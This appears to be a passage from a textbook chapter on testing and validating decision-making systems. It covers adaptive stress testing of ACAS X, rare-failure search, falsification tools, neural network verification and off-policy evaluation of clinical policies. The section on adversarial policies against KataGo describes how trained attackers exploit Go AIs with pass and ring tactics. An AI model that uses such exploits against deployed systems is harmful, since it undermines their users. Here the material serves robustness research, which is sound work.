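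Dynamic programming can solve the adversary's problem if there are few enough states. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) faced a harder problem because the FAA gave them the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Each second, the adversary chose the seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The simulator returned the probability of what had happened, whether there had been a near mid-air collision, and the miss distance.

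Their optimiser, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each point in the tree, it picks the seed x with the highest value of

Q(x) + c × √(log N / n(x))

where Q(x) is the average total reward after choosing x, N is the number of visits to that point, n(x) is the number of times it has tried x there, and c is a constant. The square root is larger for seeds it has seldom tried, which keeps the search from settling too early. Now and then it adds a new seed. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and then updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations it returns the best run, which anyone can replay exactly from its seeds.

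### What the search found in ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 simulations for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25. Given the same computing time, random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none.

One of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The two aircraft were turning towards each other, which shortened the time available, and the first had already made two vertical manoeuvres when ACAS X advised its pilot to climb. The simulated pilots always took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and in that time the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond,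 and the near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. The run had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the simulator. Because this is a density rather than a probability, it is useful mainly for comparing runs in the same simulator.

Lee and colleagues considered many of the failures very unlikely in service, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the advisory before complying, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerating vertically towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator probably made such blunders too common, because it left out the warning about nearby traffic that real crews get before any advisory to manoeuvre.

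A failure with three aircraft was more worrying. Collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while the other two fly around it. In the encounters the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and none gained any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

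The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other succeeded. Across 2,700 starting situations, the adversary found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed (from 10 of the situations) and 39 in which only TCAS failed (from 22). In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft was turning while climbing very fast. TCAS avoided the collision by alerting earlier. ACAS X alerts later to spare crews unnecessary advisories, and in this case it alerted too late to prevent the collision.

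Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on a failure that is only locally the most likely. Even when the search succeeds, the bound applies to each single run, not to the total probability of failure. A typical run of the toy problem has about 20 kicks and is some 130,000 times less likely than the three-kick collision, but there are about 10¹⁷ different runs with 20 kicks. Nearly all the collision probability can therefore lie in runs that are individually far less likely than the one the search returns.

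### Learning where to look from weaker agents

An adversary can be rewarded for near misses only if the test measures how close the agent came to failing, and some tests record only whether it failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, addresses this problem in two simulated tasks. One agent drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joints standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose only the starting situation, which was the shape of the track or the initial pose.

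The agents failed so rarely that random testing would need many episodes to find a failure. The median failure rate among five humanoid agents was one in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000. A team that ran as many episodes in testing as in training could easily have concluded that the agent never fell.

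Uesato and colleagues used training records to help find failures, because an agent fails much more often while it is still learning. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

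| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

A simpler method reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed under others.

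Importance sampling with the predictor also reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate. Because chance events during a run still affected whether the agent failed, the best scheme raised the probability of testing a starting condition in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. A condition that leads to failure 1% of the time therefore gets a tenth of the extra weight of one that always does. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

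The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the team picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Later versions were not always more reliable than earlier ones, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

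The method relies on the finished agent failing in situations like those where earlier versions failed. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct testing away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but random testing does little to find the rare failures that made the predictor necessary.

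### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a board game, the adversary can be the other player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They rewarded it for winning, not for making moves that ordinary opponents would make.

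Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then blocked that tactic and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not recognize the danger. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

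Amateurs can beat both adversaries, which play Go badly apart from their one exploit. KataGo beats professionals, so its average strength did not predict its worst-case performance. Human experts could also learn the ring attack and use it without a computer. The attack also worked on other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

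In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary beat a later version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. For the second defence, the researchers trained the attacker and the defender alternately for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

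*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two types and cuts the success rate of the existing ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. A harder and more relevant test is to train a new attacker against the defended program. In experiments by Tseng and colleagues, defences that worked against known attacks failed this test.

### Falsification in 2026

Researchers compare falsification tools each year in a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. Each tool gets a simulated machine and a requirement in temporal logic, and many use the robustness margin to guide the search towards a violation. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools and names no winner. One requirement was that a car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The results below are for inputs in a fixed format, with ten trials for each method.

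| Method | Trials that found a violation | Average simulations in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | – |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | – |
| ATheNA | 0 | – |
| ForeSee | 8 | 473 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 31 |
| Part-X | 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 1 |

CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewards it at each step for moving the system towards a violation. Part-X repeatedly divides the space of inputs and concentrates on the parts where a violation seems possible. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs. Its prompts kept signal names such as "throttle" and "brake", so the model probably inferred that full throttle and no braking would break a speed limit. Such inference doesn't always help. On a requirement about the distances between five cars in a line, GLLMPro found a violation in only 7 of 10 trials, while random sampling found one in all 10, after an average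 of 37 simulations.

Many of the competition's machines have only one or two inputs that vary over time. Agents that see through a camera are harder to test, because each image depends on where the agent has already moved, so a tester can't choose it freely. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues search over whole environments instead, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024; published in a journal in May 2026). Their method moves some of the obstacles on a track and reruns the simulation only from the moment the car would first have seen a difference. It can also favour environments that brought the car closer to a crash.

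The experiment tested the new method on a car steered by a neural network, with three obstacles on a winding track. Random sampling needed an average of 182 environments and 11,564 control decisions to cause a crash. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of where failures are likely, needed 123 environments and 7,901 decisions. The best version of the new method needed 89 environments and 4,524 decisions, about 60% fewer decisions than random sampling. But the car crashed in roughly one random environment in 182, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method finds failures that happen once in a million runs.

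### Empty searches and long lists of failures

A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. ARIsTEO and ATheNA each failed ten times to find a violation of the speed requirement that GLLMPro violated with a single simulation. Lee and colleagues likewise caution that in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where their search found no near-collision, the search may have missed one or none may have been reachable.

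Random sampling is less efficient than directed search at finding failures, but when it finds none, it still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. In the competition, ten trials of 1,500 simulations each found no failures, so the failure rate on randomly drawn inputs is below 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence. A directed search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because the assumptions that guide its choice of cases may be wrong.

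A search that finds no failures is informative only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious fault. If its search would find such a fault 80% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%. The team can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in copies of the agent, though the method may be worse at finding natural faults than planted ones.

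Part-X tries to bound its search results by estimating what share of the input space fails. For one requirement on the five cars, it found no violation and reported a 95% interval of zero to zero, yet CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in 8 of 10 trials. A failing region can be so small that its share rounds to zero, and another search can still find a failure in it. No tool found a violation of a requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser. The requirement may always hold, or all the tools may miss the same violations.

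Counts of failures found by search are also poor estimates of the failure rate. The search found near-collisions in 18% of its two-aircraft encounters. Analysts also simulated about six million encounters from the same airspace model, with a later version of ACAS X and no adversary, and near-collisions occurred in 0.017%. The first figure is about a thousand times higher because the adversary got 2,000 attempts at each encounter and kept the worst. More attempts would have raised it further without making the system any less safe. The failures found can also include many variations on one fault. For example, the 28 failures of ACAS X relative to TCAS came from only 10 starts.

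### Following every run at once

Proof is possible when one calculation can cover infinitely many runs. **Reachability analysis** starts with a set of states, computes a set containing every state the system could reach in one step, and repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets contains a failure state, no run from the starting set can fail.

The proof covers every state of the toy problem in which the aircraft is at or above the intruder's altitude, is not descending, and has 20 seconds left. It assumes that the aircraft gets a climb advisory at once and keeps it. Starting higher or climbing faster never makes the aircraft end up lower, so the proof only needs to check the lowest possible path, which starts in level flight at the intruder's altitude. The result depends on how large a kick the proof allows.

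| Largest random change in vertical rate each second | Lowest possible final altitude relative to the intruder | Does this rule out a collision? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 85 m above | yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 67.5 m above | yes |
| 1 m/s | 0 m | no |
| 2 m/s (the toy's actual value) | 190 m below | no |

No policy could pass with the toy's real kicks, because the kicks can change the vertical rate twice as fast as an advisory can. An unlucky enough series of kicks can therefore overpower any climb. Reachability analysis gives that series the same weight as an ordinary run, because it covers every possible run regardless of probability.

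One alternative is to calculate the probability of a collision, which dynamic programming can do for a small enough problem. Another is to limit the disturbances that the proof covers, but the proof may then cover too few runs to be useful. From level flight 40 seconds out, there are 3,201 ways to have at most two kicks, and none ends in a collision under the hand-written rule. That is a complete proof for those runs, but fewer than one run in a billion has so few kicks.

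For more complicated systems, computers usually can't calculate the exact reachable set, so they enclose it in a larger, simpler shape. If this shape contains no failures, the proof holds. If it contains one, the system may be able to reach that failure, or the failure may lie only in the extra space the shape added. Elimelech and colleagues note that the general reachability problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every system. Methods for neural network controllers work when the network has a suitable known structure or few inputs.

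### Checking the networks that replace ACAS X tables

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories and originally needed a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks totaling a few megabytes. A program can inspect the table's finite list of entries, but the networks also produce outputs for all the values in between, and some of those outputs could be wrong.

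Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues developed a method for checking these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units of a type called ReLU, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With each unit fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

A network with two units shows how a program can avoid most of that work. Let its output be

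y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between −1 and 2, and suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Taken separately, the first unit gives at most 2 and the second at least 0, so a quick bound on y is 2, which is not good enough. The program then splits the problem. If x is at most 1, the second unit is off and y is at most 1. If x is above 1, both units are on and y is exactly 1. The requirement therefore holds for every x in the range. The program never has to consider the pattern with the first unit off and the second on, because no x produces it.

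Reluplex starts with a linear version of the problem and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It proved, for example, that certain networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It also found a counterexample to the property that, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was to turn weakly left, the network either continues that advisory or advises "clear of conflict". Some checks ran out of time.

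Later tools, such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, calculate tighter bounds before they split and can handle much larger networks. For large networks, they mostly prove narrow properties, for example that small changes to one image's pixels will not change its label. These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the deployed network can in rare cases behave differently from the one in the proof.

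A correct answer from the network also doesn't guarantee a safe flight. Each advisory changes how the aircraft moves, and so changes the network's next input. A proof that the network never gives the all-clear when an intruder is straight ahead does not establish that it will advise a turn early enough or that it won't switch back and forth between advisories. Elimelech and colleagues therefore consider checking the network in isolation inadequate for requirements on the whole system.

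### Proofs about ACAS X advisories

Proving that an advisory keeps aircraft apart requires a model that includes their motion. A **hybrid system** combines quantities that change continuously, such as altitude, with events that happen at a single moment, such as a new advisory. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses a computer-checked logic for such systems to work out where each advisory is safe.

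The toy problem gives a simple version of their argument. A level aircraft at altitude h above the intruder gets a climb advisory t seconds before they meet. The pilot responds after δ seconds, then accelerates upwards at a rate a until the aircraft climbs at speed v. If there is time to reach that speed, the final gap is

h + v × (t − δ) − v² / (2a)

If v is 5 metres per second, a is 1 metre per second squared and the delay is five seconds, an aircraft that starts at the intruder's altitude needs at least 17.5 seconds to open a gap of 50 metres. The formula covers every altitude and time, including those between the points of any table. A program can then check whether each advisory in the table falls inside its safe region.

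Jeannin and colleagues found states in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave an advisory that conflicted with their theorem. Some of these conflicts are not faults in the logic, because there is too little time for any advisory to work. An advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it to the end may also be acceptable if the system can still strengthen or reverse it in time. They extended their proof to cover these later advisories.

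The theorem holds only under its assumptions, which include a limit on the pilot's delay, a minimum acceleration and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. If the toy's pilot takes eight seconds to respond instead of five, the aircraft loses 15 metres of separation. Most of the failures from adaptive stress testing involved turns or sudden vertical manoeuvres, which the theorem doesn't cover, so they don't contradict it. Kouskoulas and colleagues later extended the proofs to aircraft that accelerate unpredictably within set limits. A proof with weaker assumptions covers more of real flying, but fewer advisories pass, since each one has to work against a wider range of manoeuvres.

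These exhaustive methods have trouble with large state spaces, so engineers often simplify the model or check only part of the system, as Lee and colleagues describe. A simulation-based search can run the actual software with detailed models of sensors and pilots, but it can't rule out failures that it misses.

Nobody has a complete mathematical model of the websites, files and people that a language-model agent will deal with, so nobody can prove that the agent will behave safely in general. Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around the agent, for instance that a permission check blocks every payment above a set limit. If every payment goes through the check, this guarantee holds whatever the language model outputs, but the agent can still send any number of smaller payments to the wrong person.

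## Judging a policy from records of past decisions

Aircraft control policies can be tested in simulation, where crashes hurt no one. Patients in intensive care are harder to simulate, and trying an unproven treatment policy on them could kill some of them. But hospitals have records of how doctors treated earlier patients and which of them survived. **Off-policy evaluation** uses such records to estimate how well a new policy would have done, even though the doctors used their own judgement rather than following that policy.

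### Reweighting the patients

The standard method is importance sampling, with the doctors' habits in place of a proposal distribution that validators design. A patient's response to a treatment doesn't depend on who chose it, so those probabilities cancel, as in the earlier derivation. A patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / β(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses treatment a for a patient in state s, and β(a | s) is the probability that the doctors did. The estimate is the average, over all patients, of w times the outcome.

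Suppose 1,000 patients each had ten decisions between two treatments, and 60% of the time the doctors chose the treatment the new policy recommends. If the new policy always picks that treatment, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.6, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Only 0.6¹⁰ of the patients, or 0.6%, match at all ten steps, so the estimate depends entirely on about six patients, each with a weight of 165.

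If eight patients happen to match and seven of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 7 × 165 / 1,000, or 116%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Here it gives 7/8, or 88%. The method introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on only eight patients.

The **effective sample size** is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision:

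ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the effective sample size is about 6. If the new policy picked its preferred treatment only 80% of the time, each recorded treatment that matched its preference would multiply the patient's weight by 1.33, and each one that didn't would multiply it by 0.5. Every patient would then have a nonzero weight, and the effective sample size would be about 214.

Analysts don't know exactly how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, so they have to estimate those probabilities from the same records. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, calls the quality of that estimate critical. If the true probability is 0.6 at each of ten steps and the analyst uses 0.55, a patient whose treatments all match the policy's gets 2.4 times the correct weight. And if doctors never gave a treatment to patients in some state, no weighting of the records can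 show how those patients would have responded to it.

### Predicting the outcomes

Analysts can instead fit a model that predicts the outcome of each treatment in each state, then average its predictions for the treatments the new policy would choose. For a sequence of decisions, fitted Q-evaluation does this by working back from the last decision, as in dynamic programming. The estimate uses data from every patient and varies less, but its accuracy depends on the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

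A **doubly robust** estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted patients to correct it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-policy Learning for Runtime Uncertainty*, give the formula for a single decision, which amounts to

estimate = average of [ prediction under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − prediction for the treatment given) ]

Suppose the model predicts 80% survival under the new policy. Doctors gave half the patients the treatment the policy recommends, so each of those patients has a weight of 2, and 70% of them survived. The correction averages ½ × 2 × (0.70 − 0.80), or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 70%. With enough data, the estimator gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too. When few patients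 received the recommended treatment, the correction is mostly noise.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. For each state, the policy suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

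In the 20% of the data that the developers set aside for validation, mortality was lower when doctors had given doses similar to those the policy suggested. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, this suggests that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians".

The evidence was much weaker than that. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Komorowski co-authored, examined a similar sepsis policy learned from the same database. An average of only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were hardly typical. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

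One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others. That estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

The fitted model was too optimistic in a different way. Survival earned 100 points and death −100, discounted by 5% per block, so a policy that saved every patient after a stay of average length would score about 50. The learned policy scored 70 under the model, which would require every patient to survive and leave in about half the average time.

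Gottesman and colleagues also tested the kind of comparison that had favoured the AI Clinician. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and mortality was lowest where the two doses matched. But they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so a large difference mainly indicated a very sick patient.

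Some researchers have stopped using these estimates for sepsis altogether, as in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021). Gottesman and colleagues thought that ignoring the records would be like telling doctors not to learn from each other. They recommended evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do, checking the effective sample size, and asking clinicians whether the policy's recommendations make sense.

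### What the doctor saw and nobody wrote down

All these estimators assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look worse to a doctor at the bedside. Of the patients who look worse, 40% will die, compared with 10% of the others, whether or not they get the drug under study. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the patients who look worse and 20% of the others. As a result, 34% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients, and the estimators would wrongly attribute the difference to the drug.

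Of the 500 treated patients, 170 die (34%), and of the 500 untreated patients, 80 die (16%). Nothing in the records justifies weighting one treated patient differently from another, so a policy of never using the drug appears to cut overall mortality from 25% to 16%. This error is due to **unmeasured confounding**. With a million patients, the confidence interval would be narrower but still centred on the wrong answer. Records from another hospital may not help, because doctors there also notice who looks ill. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says that learned treatment policies rely on the assumption of no such confounding, "which is rarely true".

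### Learning and testing on the same records

Using the same records to choose a policy and to evaluate it inflates the policy's estimated performance, even without confounding. The sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues studied chose among 25 combinations of doses in each of 750 states. Their training data held about 200,000 decisions, or roughly 11 for each combination in each state. If all 25 combinations give 70% survival in some state and doctors tried each on 11 patients, the combination with the best record will show about 94% survival on average. The optimiser will select that combination, and an evaluation on the same patients will give the same 94%. This bias, called the optimiser's curse, can occur in every state.

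Testing on separate patients removes this error, although the result can depend on how the patients are divided. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) therefore uses several splits. Building a simulator from the records does not solve the problem. Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* that a simulator can't independently certify a policy optimised against it. They describe a policy for weaning patients off heart pumps that was learned from 379 patients. Its developers estimated its value only inside a model fitted to the same kind of data.

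Testing on separate patients also doesn't help if the developers distort the training and test records in the same way. Many teams average measurements over fixed blocks of time, as the AI Clinician's developers did with four-hour blocks. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines real cases in which a nurse or doctor measured a patient's glucose and then adjusted the insulin. When both events fell in the same block, the processed data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, so the cause of the adjustment looked like its result.

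They then trained policies on data from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, one of the few conditions with a simulator good enough to replace some animal studies. Every policy trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, while its predictions on the unprocessed data were reasonably accurate. The simulated clinician acted at random times, which real clinicians don't, so the size of the effect in hospitals may differ.

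### Newer policies and outside hospitals

Recent studies test learned policies on records from hospitals outside the training data. The largest cited here is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Its rule decides each hour whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained it on records from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%.

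Weighted importance sampling estimated a 31-point reward advantage for the rule, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule advised. But this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

They also calculated an **E-value**, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. Deaths were common in these patients, so the calculation takes the square root of the odds ratio, 0.81, as an approximate risk ratio of 0.9. Turned over, this is R = 1.11, and

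E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A hidden variable could therefore account for the whole association if it made doctors 1.46 times as likely to act as the rule advised and lowered the risk of death by the same factor. If both factors were about 1.27, that would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Such a variable is plausible because the records did not include where the infection was or how soon doctors dealt with its source. An attentive team might both start vasopressin early and treat the infection fast.

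A policy's advantage can also shrink in a new hospital. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) reports an estimated reward of 0.0 for its insulin policy and −1.29 for clinicians on 920 test patients from the original source. On 649 patients from outside that source, the estimates were −0.63 and −1.02, so the policy's advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39.

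### Keeping current practice unless a change is safe

**Safe policy improvement** means replacing the current policy only if the new one is no worse, with a stated level of confidence. The simplest version requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the improvement to be above zero. The vasopressin rule passes this test on the outside hospitals but fails it on the 628 test patients from California, because the interval for them runs from −48 to 129.

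In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied the idea to a risk assessment for people under arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment gives points for factors such as past convictions and flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a violent crime before trial. Judges see the flag when they decide on bail. Importance weighting can't evaluate a different threshold because the four-point rule was always followed, so the records include no one with five points, for example, who wasn't flagged.

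The researchers had data on 1,891 cases from an experiment that showed the judge the assessment in a random half, so they could estimate the effect of showing it at each points total. To fill in the missing combinations, they assumed the effect changes from one total to the next by at most three times the largest jump they had observed. This left a range of possible effects. They judged each threshold by the worst case in that range, with 80% confidence, and kept the existing threshold unless another did better.

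The safe choice depends on how much worse a violent crime is than a flag. If a crime is less than 11 times as bad, the safe choice is to raise the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. If it is more than 11 times as bad, the safe choice is to change nothing. The break-even point is 11 because, in the worst case, raising the threshold would lead to about one extra violent crime for every 11 flags removed.

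A flag has its effect mainly through the judge's response to it. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the judge's decision to require cash bail as a harm, instead of the flag itself, they found no change that was safe at any meaningful level of confidence. The 80% also depends on the assumption about gradual change, which the data can't confirm. A policy that is no worse on average can still be worse for some groups.

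### From records to a trial

A poor result on past records can be enough to reject a policy. Confounding may occasionally make a good policy look bad, but patients then get the care they would have had anyway. If the effective sample size is tiny, the records can't support a judgement either way.

A good result can justify a supervised trial, provided it holds up on outside records and clinicians find the recommendations sensible. It doesn't justify letting the policy treat patients unsupervised, because a modest hidden confounder could account for the whole improvement. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

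Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from records and found that 45 had evaluated them only on past data and only three had tested them prospectively in people. Testing of the AI Clinician has progressed slowly since 2018. Its developers checked it against four clinical hazards, then ran it in "shadow mode", in which the doctors on duty did not see its suggestions. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, describes a follow-up bedside study in four intensive care units and lists it as not yet enrolling.

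*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) identifies ten randomised trials of related systems, with about 100,000 patients in all. In eight trials, the system improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. The system reduced mortality in only two trials, and both tested systems that predict or warn of deterioration, not treatment policies.

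A trial of a learned policy for sending mental health text messages shows why a control group matters. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that depression scores fell by an average of 25% across all participants, including those whose messages the policy did not choose, but the policy did not improve outcomes overall.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an insulin-dosing system in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system had already matched senior physicians on past records and passed a small feasibility trial. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with senior physicians. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so any shortfall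 was probably smaller than the 6 points the researchers had agreed in advance to tolerate. Physicians reviewed all 760 recommendations and accepted 752, so the trial tested the system only under supervision.

A randomised trial with 2,050 participants is comparing a lower and a higher norepinephrine dose as the threshold for adding vasopressin. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, it was due to finish collecting its main results in July 2026. A good result for the lower dose would support starting vasopressin earlier, but it would not validate the learned rule, which also depends on organ failure, lactate levels and the time since shock began.

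## Trials in the real environment and the decision to deploy

A live trial puts the agent among real sensors, crews and traffic, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. Trials stay small because they cost money, take time and can hurt people. They are good for checking the simulator and finding common problems, but testers have to rely on simulation for rare failures.

### Flight tests of ACAS Xa

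In developmental flight tests, crews fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace. The ACAS Xa team ran two major tests, which together produced the 279 encounters mentioned earlier. According to Katz and colleagues, the tests supplied data for correcting the simulators, produced pilots' comments on the alerts, and exposed several performance problems in the system. Such tests are not meant to prove that a system meets its safety requirements.

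They are far too small for that. If the 279 encounters had been a random sample, a fault that appears in 1% of encounters would have had a 94% chance of showing up at least once, but a fault that appears in 0.1% would have had only a 24% chance, and near-collisions are rarer than that.

Once the system was fairly mature, line pilots flew with it across the United States for nine months, in whatever traffic they met. This operational evaluation mainly tested whether the alerts were acceptable in everyday flying. It showed that the team needed to adjust the trackers and change the logic for traffic alerts, which warn a crew about a nearby aircraft without telling them to manoeuvre. The simulator behind the adaptive stress tests left out traffic alerts, so searches in it could not have found faults in that logic. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s found problems with surveillance and led to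 several changes in the TCAS alerts.

Even nine months of real flying provides almost no direct evidence about collisions. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and collide in mid-air about once every 650 million hours. If all of them had carried ACAS Xa for nine months, the chance of a collision at the existing rate would have been about one in twelve.

The rules for using the system cover people as well as equipment. Pilots must give a collision avoidance advisory priority over an air traffic controller's instruction, and controllers must stop giving separation guidance to an aircraft once they know it is responding to an advisory. In the Überlingen collision, one of the two crews followed the controller instead of its advisory.

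### From silent running to limited release

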